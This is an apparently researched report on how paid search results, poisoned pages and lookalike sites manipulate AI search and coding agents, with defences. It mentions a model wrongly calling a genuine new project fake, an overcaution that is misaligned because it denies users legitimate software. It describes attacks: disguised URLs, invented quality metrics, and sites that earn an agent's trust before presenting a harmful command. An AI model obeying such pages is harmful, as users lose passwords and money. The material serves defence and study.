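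Models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the disguised addresses, even with a prompt to watch for attacks. Disguises that used a famous name, such as putting Quillpack's address in front of the attacker's domain, worked 61% of the time on average. Phrases that described the site as a popular service worked 72% of the time. To explain the lower rate for famous names, Kong and colleagues suggest that models have seen the real addresses of famous sites in training and can sometimes detect an imitation.

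Newer and stronger models might do considerably better. The 12 models tested include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 2, and none is from 2026. The lowest rates also depend partly on the method, because when a model accepted fewer than 10% of the addresses in a setting, the researchers used another model to rewrite the disguises. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted none of the package-tracking addresses at first, but 34% after the rewriting.

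In this test, a malicious user gave the agent the address. A search agent usually also sees a title and some text, and can compare several results. This might help the agent or give the attacker more room to persuade it. The experiment most closely resembles an agent deciding whether to follow a bare link in a message or a tool's reply.

Kong and colleagues also trained a small model, URLGuard, on 280 examples to screen addresses before an agent used them. In nine settings outside its training data, it reduced the acceptance rate of an easily fooled Llama 2 model from about 98% to 17%. A filter that rejected every address would do even better on this measure, so the result is useful only alongside a count of the genuine addresses URLGuard blocks.

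### What the three tests measure

| | SearchGEO | SafeSearch | MalURLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplies | One or three of up to ten search results | One page added to five search results | An address given to the agent |
| What counts as success | The answer recommends an invented brand | The answer causes the harm planned for that case | The model accepts the address |
| Models | 13, up to spring 2026 | 17, mostly from 2025 | 12, none from 2026 |
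| Range of success rates | 0% to 31.4% | 4.6% to 90.5% | 32.9% to 99.9% |

The last row can't be used to rank the dangers, because the three tests count different events at different points in the attack. In an attack on someone who wants Quillpack, MalURLBench would cover whether the agent opens the page, while SearchGEO and SafeSearch would cover whether it repeats what it read. Multiplying the tests' percentages would not give the chance of an infection, because the percentages come from different models and tasks and leave out the other steps of the attack.

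Both search experiments used saved or altered search results because manipulating a live search engine could harm real users. About 30% of the genuine results in SearchGEO had only a summary because the researchers couldn't fetch the page, so the model had less evidence against the false results. But Chen and colleagues think the shorter texts may have made their success rates slightly lower than full pages would have.

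Language models judged the answers in both studies. In SearchGEO, GPT-5.4-mini wrote the first drafts of the false pages, was one of the models tested, and judged the results. Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's answers and reached the same verdict on all of them. Having Claude rewrite a sample of the pages changed at most one of the 308 results. In SafeSearch, two people checked 200 answers and agreed with the model judge on 96% and 98% of them. Judging errors therefore can't explain the large differences between models.

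A more serious gap is that the researchers tested models in their own software rather than the assistants people use. ChatGPT and the Gemini app may filter results or add instructions that change the outcome. According to Luo and colleagues, none of the 34 studies in their survey ran a complete poisoning attack on a commercial product. The BBC journalist's hot-dog page showed that false pages can mislead live assistants, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

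None of these tests labeled the false page as sponsored. Agents slightly penalize sponsored products, so the rates might be a little lower if an assistant received a malicious ad with its label intact.

### Tests of newer models

In a televised consumer investigation in China in March 2026, investigators promoted a nonexistent fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, with fake expert reviews, rankings and customer comments posted across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a controlled version of this attack in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* and tested it on ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol.

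The study mixed 770 false pages into about 72,000 real ones and asked the models 120 shopping questions. The false pages came in three versions. The first only asserted the claim about a fake brand, the second worked it into a natural-looking guide or review, and the third added ratings, certificates and reports that seemed to confirm it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which three of the models recommended the fake brand once it had appeared in their search results. The second figure in each cell is the rate when the prompt warned of poisoned pages.

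| Model | Bare claim | Guide or review | Apparent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 → 17 | 39 → 20 | 52 → 33 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 → 33 | 48 → 49 | 47 → 43 |
| Kimi-K3 | 38 → 11 | 32 → 24 | 36 → 19 |

Newer models are therefore not generally safe from this kind of manipulation. Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse in this test than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in SearchGEO, but differences between the tests could explain the gap. This test counted a weak endorsement such as "worth considering" as a failure, and a model may be less careful about a fitness tracker than about medicine or money. Each figure seems to come from only about 60 cases, so small differences, like the change from 48% to 49% for GPT-5.6-sol, are not meaningful.

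The warning made agents check more, and the share that found new, independent evidence about the fake brand rose from about 2% to 17%. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads to correction, but based on their figures, the larger problem seems to be that agents rarely check a claim they have already accepted. With the warning, this happened in only 23 recorded cases across all ten models, and in 17 of them the agent dropped the fake brand. Agents given the warning also made 1.8 more tool calls per question and used about a quarter more text on average, and their answers became slightly less useful.

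Letting the model reason for longer helped in both cases the researchers tried. Without the warning, it reduced Kimi-K3's rate from 48% to 38% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 50% to 34%.

Luo and colleagues ran an experiment in November with 3,520 research tasks on a simulated web. Pages optimised to promote a product and pages with hidden instructions had almost no effect. In a subtler attack, the attacker invented a measure of quality, which the agent then used to compare products. This made the attacker's product the top choice in 16% to 28% of the reports. A page might claim, for example, that experts judge document converters by a "layout retention score", which is published only for the attacker's product. An agent could then carefully look up this score for every converter and still be relying on a measure the attacker made up.

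Another attack exploits the trust a website earns by being useful. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, built websites that gave coding agents five pieces of correct, checkable help and then presented a harmful action as the next step, such as running untrusted code, sending out private data or deleting files. The attack succeeded in 48 of 56 simulated office tasks with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, and in 38 and 34 of the 56 with two Chinese coding agents. The agents could have finished every task without the harmful step.

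Xu and colleagues counted a task as a success for the attacker if either of two attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. Their attacker also has to know the victim's software and working procedures in detail, so the method would suit an attack on one company better than an ad aimed at everyone who wants to install Quillpack. But a lookalike site with genuine documentation and one altered command relies on the same kind of trust.

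## How an agent should weigh where a source comes from and who profits

In the SafeSearch tests, GPT-5-mini followed false pages less often when its reasoning considered their credibility. Psychologists call this kind of care epistemic vigilance, which means monitoring a speaker's reliability and motives. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in AI agents, cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning it was privately funded. An agent that applies the same care to search results must decide what a payment indicates, and economists have argued for opposite answers.

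### Advertising as a sign of quality

In 1974 the economist Phillip Nelson divided a product's qualities into those a buyer can inspect before paying and those a buyer can judge only by using the product. LibreTexts' *Advertising as Information* explains that buyers don't lack information about the first kind. An advertiser can claim almost anything about the second kind, so Nelson argued that buyers learn less from the ad's claims than from the company's willingness to pay for the ad.

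Paul Milgrom and John Roberts formally modelled this idea in 1986. Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008) summarise the mechanism in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice When Price and Advertising Signal Product Quality*. Makers of good products get more repeat sales, so each first sale from an ad is worth more to them.

Suppose an ad costs $10 for each new customer and a document converter costs $4 a year. Customers of a good converter stay for five years and pay $20, while customers of a bad one leave after paying $4 for one year. Only the maker of the good converter can afford the ad. A buyer who understands this can infer quality from the ad even if it contains only a name.

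Bill Gross, who founded the early search-advertising company Overture, similarly wanted to clean up search engine results by using "money as a filter".

### Adverse selection in search ads

Adverse selection occurs when an offer attracts a disproportionate number of bad participants because nobody can easily distinguish them from good ones. Edelman (2006), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether search ads have this problem. He collected up to 50 organic and 50 sponsored results for each of 1,397 popular searches in January 2006, and looked up each site's safety rating from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave every sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs it found and scan for spyware.

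| Search engine | Untrustworthy organic results | Untrustworthy sponsored results |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.04% | 5.93% |
| Yahoo | 1.55% | 5.40% |
| MSN | 2.46% | 6.01% |
| AOL | 2.79% | 7.20% |
| Ask | 3.12% | 8.20% |

Sponsored results were about twice as likely as organic ones to be untrustworthy at Google, and 3.5 times as likely at Yahoo. The gap at Google was narrower for the top position, where 4.44% of sponsored results were untrustworthy, against 2.73% of organic ones. Edelman's explanation is that bad sites can afford ads at least as easily as good ones, but find it harder to get links from other websites, which partly determine organic rankings.

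These percentages are too old to use as estimates for today's search engines. "Untrustworthy" also covered sites that sent a lot of junk mail, so the percentages don't measure malware alone. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. The study is still good evidence against Gross's view, because the same pattern appeared at all five search engines and payment evidently didn't filter out the bad sites.

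Both views may be right about different products. *Quality Uncertainty and Adverse Selection in Sponsored Search Markets*, by Animesh, Ramachandran and Viswanathan, compared what advertisers bid with the quality of their products. According to Edelman's summary, better firms bid more where buyers could inspect the product before buying, and worse firms bid more where buyers couldn't.

### One sale is enough

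In the model of Milgrom and Roberts, a bad seller doesn't advertise because it sells to each customer only once. But an attacker can profit from a single sale. In the earlier example, each infected computer cost the attacker $100 in ads. If the stolen passwords and wallet files bring in $200 on average, the attacker more than recovers the cost of the ads without any repeat business.

Bagwell and Overgaard (2005), in *Look How Little I'm Advertising!*, studied a market without repeat purchases and found that a high-quality firm would advertise less than it would if buyers could see its quality. Other economists have described conditions in which advertising signals quality even without repeat purchases, so the lack of them alone doesn't rule out such a signal. But malware also breaks other assumptions behind the signalling argument.

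The prospect of repeat sales keeps a seller honest only if buyers discover the product's quality by using it. An infostealer that arrives with a working copy of Quillpack gives its victim no reason to complain, and someone who loses money weeks later may never connect the theft with the download. Buyers also have to know whom to avoid next time. Klein and Leffler (1981) state this assumption explicitly in their account of repeat sales, *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. An attacker who uses Quillpack's name and a new domain has no reputation to lose.

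For ad spending to show confidence in a product, the advertiser must also be paying for its own ads. An attacker with a hijacked account spends another company's money, so the expense isn't evidence of the attacker's confidence in the product.

The signalling argument works better for ordinary subscription software, whose makers depend on renewals. Even there, an agent has less evidence than a person who has seen a brand's ads for years. The signal comes from how much a company spends over time, and a single sponsored result shows the agent only that somebody paid a few dollars for a click.

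An agent can decode an install command before anyone runs it. This may give it an advantage over a human buyer, because it can inspect part of a risk that the buyer would discover only through use.

### A worked example

An ad label is one piece of evidence among several, and Bayes' rule shows how to combine them. Suppose Quillpack is an established program, and 0.5% of the search results that offer it are harmful (all numbers in this example are invented). Of 200,000 results, 1,000 would be harmful and 199,000 harmless.

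An agent examines one result and finds three warning signs. The table shows how many of the 200,000 results would share them. The percentages in brackets are the shares of harmful and harmless results that have each sign.

| Evidence so far | Harmful results | Harmless results | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 199,000 | 0.5% |
| It has an ad label (50% against 10%) | 500 | 19,900 | 2.5% |
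| Its domain isn't the vendor's (95% against 30%) | 475 | 5,970 | 7.4% |
| Its domain is under a month old (80% against 2%) | 380 | 119 | 76% |

The same calculation is shorter with odds, which are the number of harmful results divided by the number of harmless ones. Each sign multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two percentages:

(1 / 199) × 5 × 3.17 × 40 ≈ 3.2

Odds of 3.2 to 1 equal a 76% chance of harm. With the label alone, the result is still very probably harmless, although harm is five times as likely as before. The domain's age matters most because few harmless results have a new domain. If the label were only twice as common among harmful results, the final chance of harm would still be 56%. If the agent had no information about labels, the chance would be 39%.

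### When the signs overlap

The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent within each group. Among harmless results, for example, a new domain must be equally common on and off the vendor's site. That is false for Quillpack, whose own domain is years old. A domain less than a month old can't be Quillpack's, so the mismatch with the vendor's domain adds no information beyond the domain's age. Dropping its factor of 3.17 lowers the chance of harm from 76% to 50%.

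The ad label and the domain may also be correlated. Rivals and resellers often advertise on searches for a product's name, so harmless ads probably lead away from the vendor's site more often than harmless results in general. If 60% of harmless ads led elsewhere, instead of 30%, the chance that a result with both signs is harmful would be about 4% instead of 7%. Before multiplying, an agent should check how common a sign is among harmless results that already have the other signs.

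Attackers also respond to the signs people trust. Edelman found that 5.4% of sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of online trust seals, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. He considers a seal useful only if trustworthy sites obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test, perhaps because TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own reports. The share of certified sites that Edelman classed as untrustworthy rose from 1.8% in January 2000 to 3.4% in January 2006, though he had to judge the earlier members by their 2006 behaviour.

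BBBOnLine examined applicants for its privacy seal more closely, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy. The sample is too small to be sure that these sites were safer than average. But a sign of trustworthiness should stay useful for longer if it is hard to fake. Domain age would lose much of its value if agents relied on it, because an attacker can break into an old website or publish on Google Sites.

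### When to check

A simple decision rule is to check a source whenever the chance of harm multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of checking:

p × L > c

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an infostealer would cost the user $5,000 and a check costs $1 in computing and waiting time. The agent should then check any result whose chance of harm is above 0.02%. An ordinary result with a 0.5% chance of harm has an expected loss of $25, so the agent should check it whether or not it has an ad label.

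The label matters more when the stakes are lower. A bad recipe might waste $10 worth of ingredients. If the chance of that is 0.5%, the expected loss is 5 cents, and if it is 2.5%, the expected loss is 25 cents, so a $1 check isn't worthwhile in either case. An agent that examined every source equally closely would waste most of its effort on questions like this.

The rule assumes that a check is always right. Suppose instead that it detects 90% of harmful pages and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones, and that going without the program costs the user $50. The table gives the average cost of three policies at each chance of harm from the worked example.

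| Chance of harm | Use the page unchecked | Check first | Reject the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25 | $6 | $50 |
| 2.5% | $123 | $16 | $49 |
| 7.4% | $369 | $40 | $46 |
| 76% | $3,805 | $382 | $12 |

Checking is the cheapest policy up to about an 8.5% chance that the page is harmful. Above that, the agent should reject the page, because a check misses 10% of harmful pages and those misses become too expensive. The agent can still help the user by looking for the program elsewhere, which would bring the cost of rejection well below $50.

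The assistant's operator pays for the extra searches needed to check a source, but the harm from a bad decision, such as stolen passwords, may fall on the user. An operator that minimised only its own costs would therefore check too little. Edelman makes a similar point about search engines, which earn money when they accept an ad and can mostly ignore the harm it does.

### Why three pages by one author count once

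An agent can also easily overrate agreement between sources. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that a download site is Quillpack's real one. It then finds a review, a forum post and a news article that all describe the site as genuine. Each kind of page is twice as likely to exist if the site is genuine as if it is fake.

If three people wrote the pages independently, each page doubles the odds that the site is genuine, so together they multiply the odds by 8 and raise the chance from 50% to 89%. If one person wrote all three and always publishes in threes, the second and third pages add no evidence, because they were certain to exist once the first did. The odds then only double, and the chance rises to 67%. If the author is an attacker who would have published the pages whether or not the site was genuine, even the first page adds no evidence, and the chance stays at 50%. An agent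 should therefore count one author's pages as at most one piece of evidence.

Many sources are neither fully independent nor copies of each other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance and a correlation of ρ. A set of k such sources is worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8. No number of them is worth more than two, so an agent gains much more from one unrelated source than from several more of the same kind.

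Counting each source once can also discard real information, because two reporters at the same newspaper may have checked a fact separately. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* included 744 cases in which reports from the same source had independent errors. In every case, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave the answer that results from using only the first report from each source. For an install command, it is still better to err this way, because ignoring a genuine second report usually leads to a little extra checking, while counting an attacker three times could let them steal the user's passwords.

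Language models can also make the opposite mistake. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models two conflicting tables about invented people, places and products, and attributed each table to a different source. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. The researchers then set a government source against social media users in three ways:

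- When two different users each supplied the same table, the models' answers moved toward the users' claim by an average of 34 percentage points.
- When one user supplied the same table twice, the answers moved by 30 points, although the second copy added no evidence.
- When the table appeared once with both users' names on it, the answers moved by only 6 points.

In the first two arrangements, every model came to prefer the social media claim over the government's. Repetition of the text evidently mattered far more than support from a second person. A prompt that told models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model, Gemma 3 4B, by combining retraining with a prompt about credibility.

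In SearchGEO, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash responded to different-looking pages but hardly at all to plain repetition. The models Schuster and colleagues tested were older and had to pick an answer without reasoning first, which may have made them more easily influenced by plain repetition. In both experiments, the models did not reliably work out how many independent people supported a claim.

An agent seldom has proof that two pages share an author, but it can look for identical wording, similar publication dates and links that all lead to the same new domain. It can also check whether each page contains something its author could have learned only first-hand, such as an error message from trying the program. These signs are only moderately useful, because a page that merely repeats a claim adds little even if a different person wrote it, and language models can now easily invent first-hand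 details.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidelines on how their models should treat retrieved text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives web pages and other tool outputs no authority by default. If a page contains instructions, the model should treat them as information and judge from the context whether the user would want it to follow them. It should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask the user about any that might be intended but could do serious damage.

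OpenAI also says that an instruction file in the user's current project is likely to be more trustworthy than a text file in the downloads folder, and that a random web page "should not be trusted at all". A model should assess both the tool it calls and the server or person at the other end, since a reputable tool can still connect to a dangerous destination. When it is unclear where an instruction came from, the model should ask before taking a potentially harmful action.

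Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. It also says that Claude should treat instructions in search results and shared documents as information rather than commands.

These rules work best against a page that orders the model to do something the user never asked for. An install command on a lookalike site is harder to classify. The user asked how to install Quillpack, so following the page's instructions appears to be what the user intended. Whether those instructions are low in risk depends on who wrote the page, which the attacker has disguised. OpenAI's rule about unclear origins covers this case better, if the model recognises that the origin is unclear.

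Neither company's passage on retrieved text explains how to treat a paid result. OpenAI forbids its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other AI developers, and wants them to avoid steering users toward paid plans that don't suit them. This guidance concerns the developer's interest and doesn't cover an affiliate site the model quotes.

The guidelines describe goals, and models may not meet them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how closely the company's models follow it.

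### Start from the vendor or a package registry

An agent that needs an install command should use search results to find the vendor, then take the command from the vendor's own site. It can also start from a package registry, a public catalogue that installation tools download from. This greatly limits what a bought or manipulated search position can achieve, because the agent doesn't copy a command from whichever page ranks first.

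The agent still has to identify the real vendor, and an attacker may have placed a lookalike site at the top of that search too. Links in both directions help because an attacker can link a fake Quillpack site to the genuine code repository, but can't make the repository link back without breaking into it. If the repository, the registry entry and the website all link to one another, and the repository has years of public activity, the agent has fairly strong evidence that the site is the real vendor's. A new site and a new repository that link only to each other could both be the attacker's.

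Registries can contain malware, as ClawHub did, so an agent should follow the vendor's link to a registry entry instead of searching the registry for a likely name. Where package signatures exist, they can provide a further check.

If the agent can't identify the vendor, it can tell the user which sites it found and why it isn't sure. This is more useful than a confident command or a bare refusal.

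### Treat a missing ad label as no reassurance

In the worked example, half of the harmful results and 90% of the harmless ones had no ad label. If labels always reached the agent, a result without one would have a 0.28% chance of being harmful, down from 0.5%. The agent should still run the $1 check, because with a loss of $5,000, the expected loss is about $14.

Labels often don't reach the agent. If the agent doesn't know whether its search tool keeps them, a missing label isn't evidence either way, and the chance stays at 0.5%.

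When a paid result is labeled, the label is still informative, so an agent shouldn't ignore it. But a developer who rewards a model simply for avoiding labeled results may teach it to prefer undisclosed advertising. That preference would help attackers and take business from advertisers who followed the disclosure rules.

### Look for the author as well as the host

An agent should ask who could have written a page as well as who owns the domain. The malicious shared chats on chatgpt.com and claude.ai are the clearest reason. If the agent in the worked example attributed such a page to the vendor because of its domain, the domain would count strongly in the page's favour and the calculation would wrongly rate the page as safe.

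A page's own statement about who wrote it isn't enough to establish where it comes from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed origin changed how much weight models gave to evidence, even when nothing confirmed the claim. An attacker can therefore gain influence by writing "official documentation" at the top of a page. The agent should look for confirmation that the attacker doesn't control, such as a link from the vendor's home page.

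An agent usually has to open a page to find its author, because the short excerpts in search results are unlikely to include the byline. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that search-augmented models often answer from these excerpts without opening the sources. Those answers were more likely to be out of date and to have citations that didn't support them. An agent could reasonably answer a low-stakes question from excerpts, but it should open and read a page before passing on a command from it.

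### Tell the user who profits

A commercial interest affects some claims much more than others. Quillpack's maker profits from every new user, so its website is a poor authority on whether Quillpack is better than its rivals, but it is still the best authority on how to install Quillpack.

| Source | How to install Quillpack | Whether Quillpack is the best converter |
|---|---|---|
| Quillpack's own website | Strong evidence | Weak evidence, because its maker profits |
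| A review site that earns commission | Weak evidence, to check against the vendor's site | Weak evidence, especially about products that pay |
| A forum post by an unknown user | Weak evidence, to check against the vendor's site | Some evidence if the author has used several converters |

An agent should consider what a source gains if the user believes the particular claim it makes. If the agent discounted every source that has a stake, it would distrust the vendor's install page and might prefer an anonymous forum post, which would be less safe.

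When the agent relies on an interested source for a comparison, it should disclose that interest in the same part of the answer. One sentence is enough: "This ranking comes from a site that earns commission from the converter in first place." The user can then decide how much to discount the ranking. A citation alone won't inform most users, because few will open the source and look for a disclosure. Models may not disclose this unprompted, as the flight experiments showed.

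The wording of a disclosure also matters. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which appears to describe the e-book experiments that Li summarised, found that models instructed to persuade sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality or relevance. They also used superlatives and emotional language far more often for sponsored books, and added more caveats to the others. A user could learn that a product is sponsored and still think better of it than the facts justify. An agent can avoid this by stating plainly who pays whom.

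Disclosure protects users against biased advice much better than against malware. An attacker won't declare an interest, and the agent can't disclose a motive it hasn't detected. For an install command, finding the vendor is more important than disclosure.

### Honest advertisers, new projects and the cost of suspicion

Genuine vendors advertise, often because a rival or an impostor would otherwise appear above them. Even when the invented label is five times as common among harmful results as among harmless ones, 97.5% of labeled results are harmless. People can also learn from ads about useful products they wouldn't have found otherwise. An agent that rejected all ads would therefore lose a lot of accurate information.

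An agent doesn't have to reject ads. It can learn a product's name from an ad, then find the vendor by another route and take the install command from the vendor's own documentation instead of the ad's landing page. This does very little harm to an honest vendor, but it removes a lookalike site's only advantage.

New projects are harder to judge because they have no record to check. In the worked example, a domain less than a month old multiplied the odds of harm by 40, because few harmless pages about an established program are on domains that new. For a program released last week, nearly every page about it is new, including the genuine ones. If 80% of harmful results and 100% of harmless ones had new domains, the factor would be 0.8, and a new domain would not be a sign of harm. An agent that kept using 40 would reject almost every honest new project.

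The agent has to rely on other evidence in such cases. The project's developers may have older accounts or earlier work that links to the new site. The agent can also read a short installation script, or suggest trying the program on a machine that contains nothing valuable. If it still can't confirm the source, it should report that the project is new and unverified rather than call it fake, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with OpenClaw in several of the earlier tests.

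Blanket suspicion would also deny people a lot of useful software. Anthropic's constitution says that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'" and that failing to help usually has a downside. In the table of policies, rejecting every page with a 0.5% chance of harm led to twice the loss of using them all unchecked, and more than eight times the loss of checking first.

Asking the user about everything isn't a good alternative. OpenAI warns that frequent confirmations for trivial actions could train users to approve every request automatically. If an agent asked before every search and harmless command, the user would no longer be paying attention when it asked about an unfamiliar server. The agent should ask only when it can't establish where a command comes from, and include the evidence the user needs, such as "This command downloads a program from a site that Quillpack's own website doesn't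 mention."

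## Checks that do not depend on the model's judgement

An agent that weighs its sources carefully will still sometimes trust the wrong page, and many attacks work even when the agent has been prompted to be suspicious. The software around the model can also apply fixed rules, such as refusing to download programs from unapproved servers. These rules give the same result however persuasive a page is, but attackers can often get around them, and each rule would have missed at least one documented campaign.

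### Dropping or tagging ads

If a search provider marks its paid results, the developer of an assistant can drop them before the model sees them. An ad that an attacker buys for searches about Quillpack then never reaches the assistant. An ad blocker in the browser protects people in much the same way. Visitors reached the fake Claude Code pages of March 2026 only through sponsored Google results, so a blocker that hid those results would have kept its users from reaching the pages.

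Dropping ads would not have stopped Bing's AI search from recommending the fake OpenClaw installer, because the attackers' GitHub page was an unpaid result. It also would not have stopped the lookalike download sites that chatbots linked to, or the fake phone numbers on government websites. But dropping ads is easy, and the user loses little because the agent can usually find an honest advertiser's site another way.

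A developer who wants to keep the ads can tag them and have the software act on the tag. Suppose an assistant opens a sponsored page about Quillpack. The software records every server address on that page and blocks any command the model later proposes that contacts one of them. This works even if the model doesn't notice or remember the tag.

Attackers disguise addresses with encodings, as on the page that Dan Foley found, so the software has to decode a command before it compares addresses. It also has to exempt the genuine addresses in a faithful copy of Quillpack's documentation, or it will block the real installer too.

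Ad-blocker lists would add little protection for tool results because, as Pouryousef and colleagues found, they recognise few of the ad links there.

### Blocklists of known bad addresses

A blocklist contains addresses that somebody has already identified as harmful. Browsers, security programs and search providers can all refuse to open them, but only once the address is on the list. If an attacker uses an address for D days with steady traffic, and it reaches the list after t days, the list stops this share of the visits:

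(D − t) / D

A blocklist stops no visits to a harmful address if it adds the address only after the attacker has stopped using it. The fake OpenClaw repository was online for about eight days, so a list that added it after six days would have stopped about a quarter of the visits, assuming they were spread evenly. If an attacker changed address every two days, a list that took three days to add each one would stop no visits.

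Cloaking increases t, because a scanner that receives a decoy has nothing to report. Moving to fresh domains reduces D. The malicious shared chats on claude.ai were especially hard to list, because they averaged about six visits each.

A blocklist works better when it targets something the attackers reuse. Microsoft linked more than 150 domains to the campaign against PC enthusiasts, but the downloads came from subdomains of one domain at a dynamic DNS provider, which lets customers point a subdomain at any computer they choose. Blocking the parent domain would have stopped those downloads however many lookalike sites the attackers registered. It would also have blocked the provider's honest customers. A company can accept that for its own staff more easily than an assistant's operator can for millions of users. Microsoft also found related campaigns that used a second domain of the same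 kind, so blocking one domain would not have been enough.

### An ad annotation for tool results

Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP servers attach a standard annotation to each paid item they return. It would contain:

- a flag that marks the item as sponsored
- the advertiser's name
- the reason the server selected the item
- the commercial relationship, such as a commission
- the destination of the link

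The server would send the annotation as structured data with the result. The user's client, the program that connects the model to its tools, would display it next to the item, even if the model did not mention the payment in its answer.

The researchers want the annotation to be part of MCP itself because operators insert most of the ads the researchers could trace. A standard that only ad networks adopted would reach few servers.

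The display is harder to get right when the answer is ordinary prose. If the agent read five results and wrote one sentence recommending the rival, the client has to work out which result the sentence relied on. It could instead list every paid item the agent received, but few people would read that list after 30 tool calls.

A more serious weakness is that the operator fills in the annotation. An operator who earns a commission may lose sales by declaring it, since the agents in the mock shop were less likely to choose sponsored products. MCP's existing annotations are optional, and clients can't rely on them. A dishonest operator could leave the new fields blank.

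Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that clients and MCP directories compare each declaration with the links in the same result. If a link contained an affiliate identifier but the server had declared no commission, that would be an obvious contradiction, and a directory could remove the server. But this audit can't detect a flat monthly fee for first place, which leaves no trace in the link. It also can't confirm where a redirect leads without opening it, which may register a paid click or bring up a decoy.

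The annotation would therefore help most with honest operators, who now have no standard place for this information. It would do little against malware. An attacker could fill in every field accurately with the name and address of a lookalike site, and the malicious ad in Bing Chat also had a visible label.

### Package managers, signatures and attestations

A package manager installs a program by name from a registry. If a company lets its agents install software only from approved registries, a command that contacts an attacker's server fails. This rule would have blocked the commands on the fake Claude Code and Codex pages. It can't easily cover installing the package manager itself. People commonly install Homebrew, for example, by pasting a command from its website, and attackers advertised fake Homebrew pages in November. The rule would also have let through the malicious skills on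 ClawHub if the company had approved that registry.

Signatures add a check on the file. The publisher computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a private key. The user's computer recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature means the file is exactly what the key's owner signed, but it doesn't prove that the owner is Quillpack's maker. If the user takes the public key from the lookalike site, the attacker's signature will pass.

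A build attestation records how a file was built. When an automated service builds a package, it signs a statement that links the file's hash to a particular version of the source code. The npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python) registries both support attestations.

In the fake OpenClaw repository, the visible code came from a genuine Cloudflare project but the downloadable program was malware. An honest build service could not have produced that program from that code, so a client that required a matching attestation would have refused it. The attacker could respond by publishing malicious source code and letting the service build it, in which case the attestation would be true but the program would still be harmful. Many legitimate packages also have no attestation, so a client that required one would reject a lot of good software.

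These checks can prove who published a package and how it was built, but not that it is safe. In 2024, a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, was found to have hidden a backdoor in two releases. Both had valid signatures because the maintainer was entitled to sign them.

Signature checks could also have missed the campaign against PC enthusiasts. The malicious file came alongside a genuine program, so any signature on the program itself would still have been valid. According to Microsoft, the malware later started one of seven Windows utilities that Microsoft signs and replaced the utility's code in memory. A signature covers the file on disk, so checking it can't detect that change.

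Companies can also turn on a Windows rule, recommended by Microsoft, that blocks an executable file unless it is common enough, old enough or on a trusted list. Microsoft says customers who had its recommended rules turned on could stop the attack early. But the rule may also block a newly released legitimate program.

### What an approval prompt should show

When an agent needs the user's approval to run a command, the surrounding software should write the approval request, because a model that has trusted a lookalike site will describe the command as Quillpack's installer. The request should show both the command and the evidence about where it came from.

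Many install commands download a script and run it immediately. A server that uses cloaking could send a harmless script to the software that checks it and a harmful one a moment later. The software should therefore download the script once, then check and run that same copy.

An approval prompt that showed only the command would probably not have protected the victims of the fake Claude Code pages. They had come to install the program and pasted the command themselves, so they would presumably have approved it if an agent had asked.

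### Isolation from passwords and keys

A virtual machine or container gives a program its own files and isolates it from the rest of the computer. If the virtual machine or container holds no browser profile, keys or wallets, infostealers such as Atomic Stealer, Amatera and MacSync would have little to steal.

Isolation lowers the loss L in the earlier rule for deciding when to check a source, but not the chance of harm p. If it cuts the loss from $5,000 to $50, the expected loss from an ordinary result with a 0.5% chance of harm falls from $25 to 25 cents, so a $1 check is no longer worth its cost.

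Isolation also makes cleanup easier. The mining malware in Microsoft's campaign set up six ways to restart itself, and a background routine restored any that were missing. Deleting a disposable virtual machine removes all six.

However, an uneventful trial run in a virtual machine isn't evidence that a program is safe. The same malware shut down silently when it detected a virtual machine. Someone who tested the program there first might have seen nothing wrong and then installed it on their real computer.

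Other malware doesn't need stored passwords. GhostSocks uses the victim's internet connection, and mining software uses the processor or graphics card, so the isolated space should have limited access to all three.

Running the code in isolation would not have protected the developer who lost about $2,500 to the code ChatGPT supplied. The trading bot needed the wallet's private key to work, so the developer would have had to put the key inside the isolated environment. A separate wallet with a small balance would have limited the loss.

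### Warnings about pasted commands
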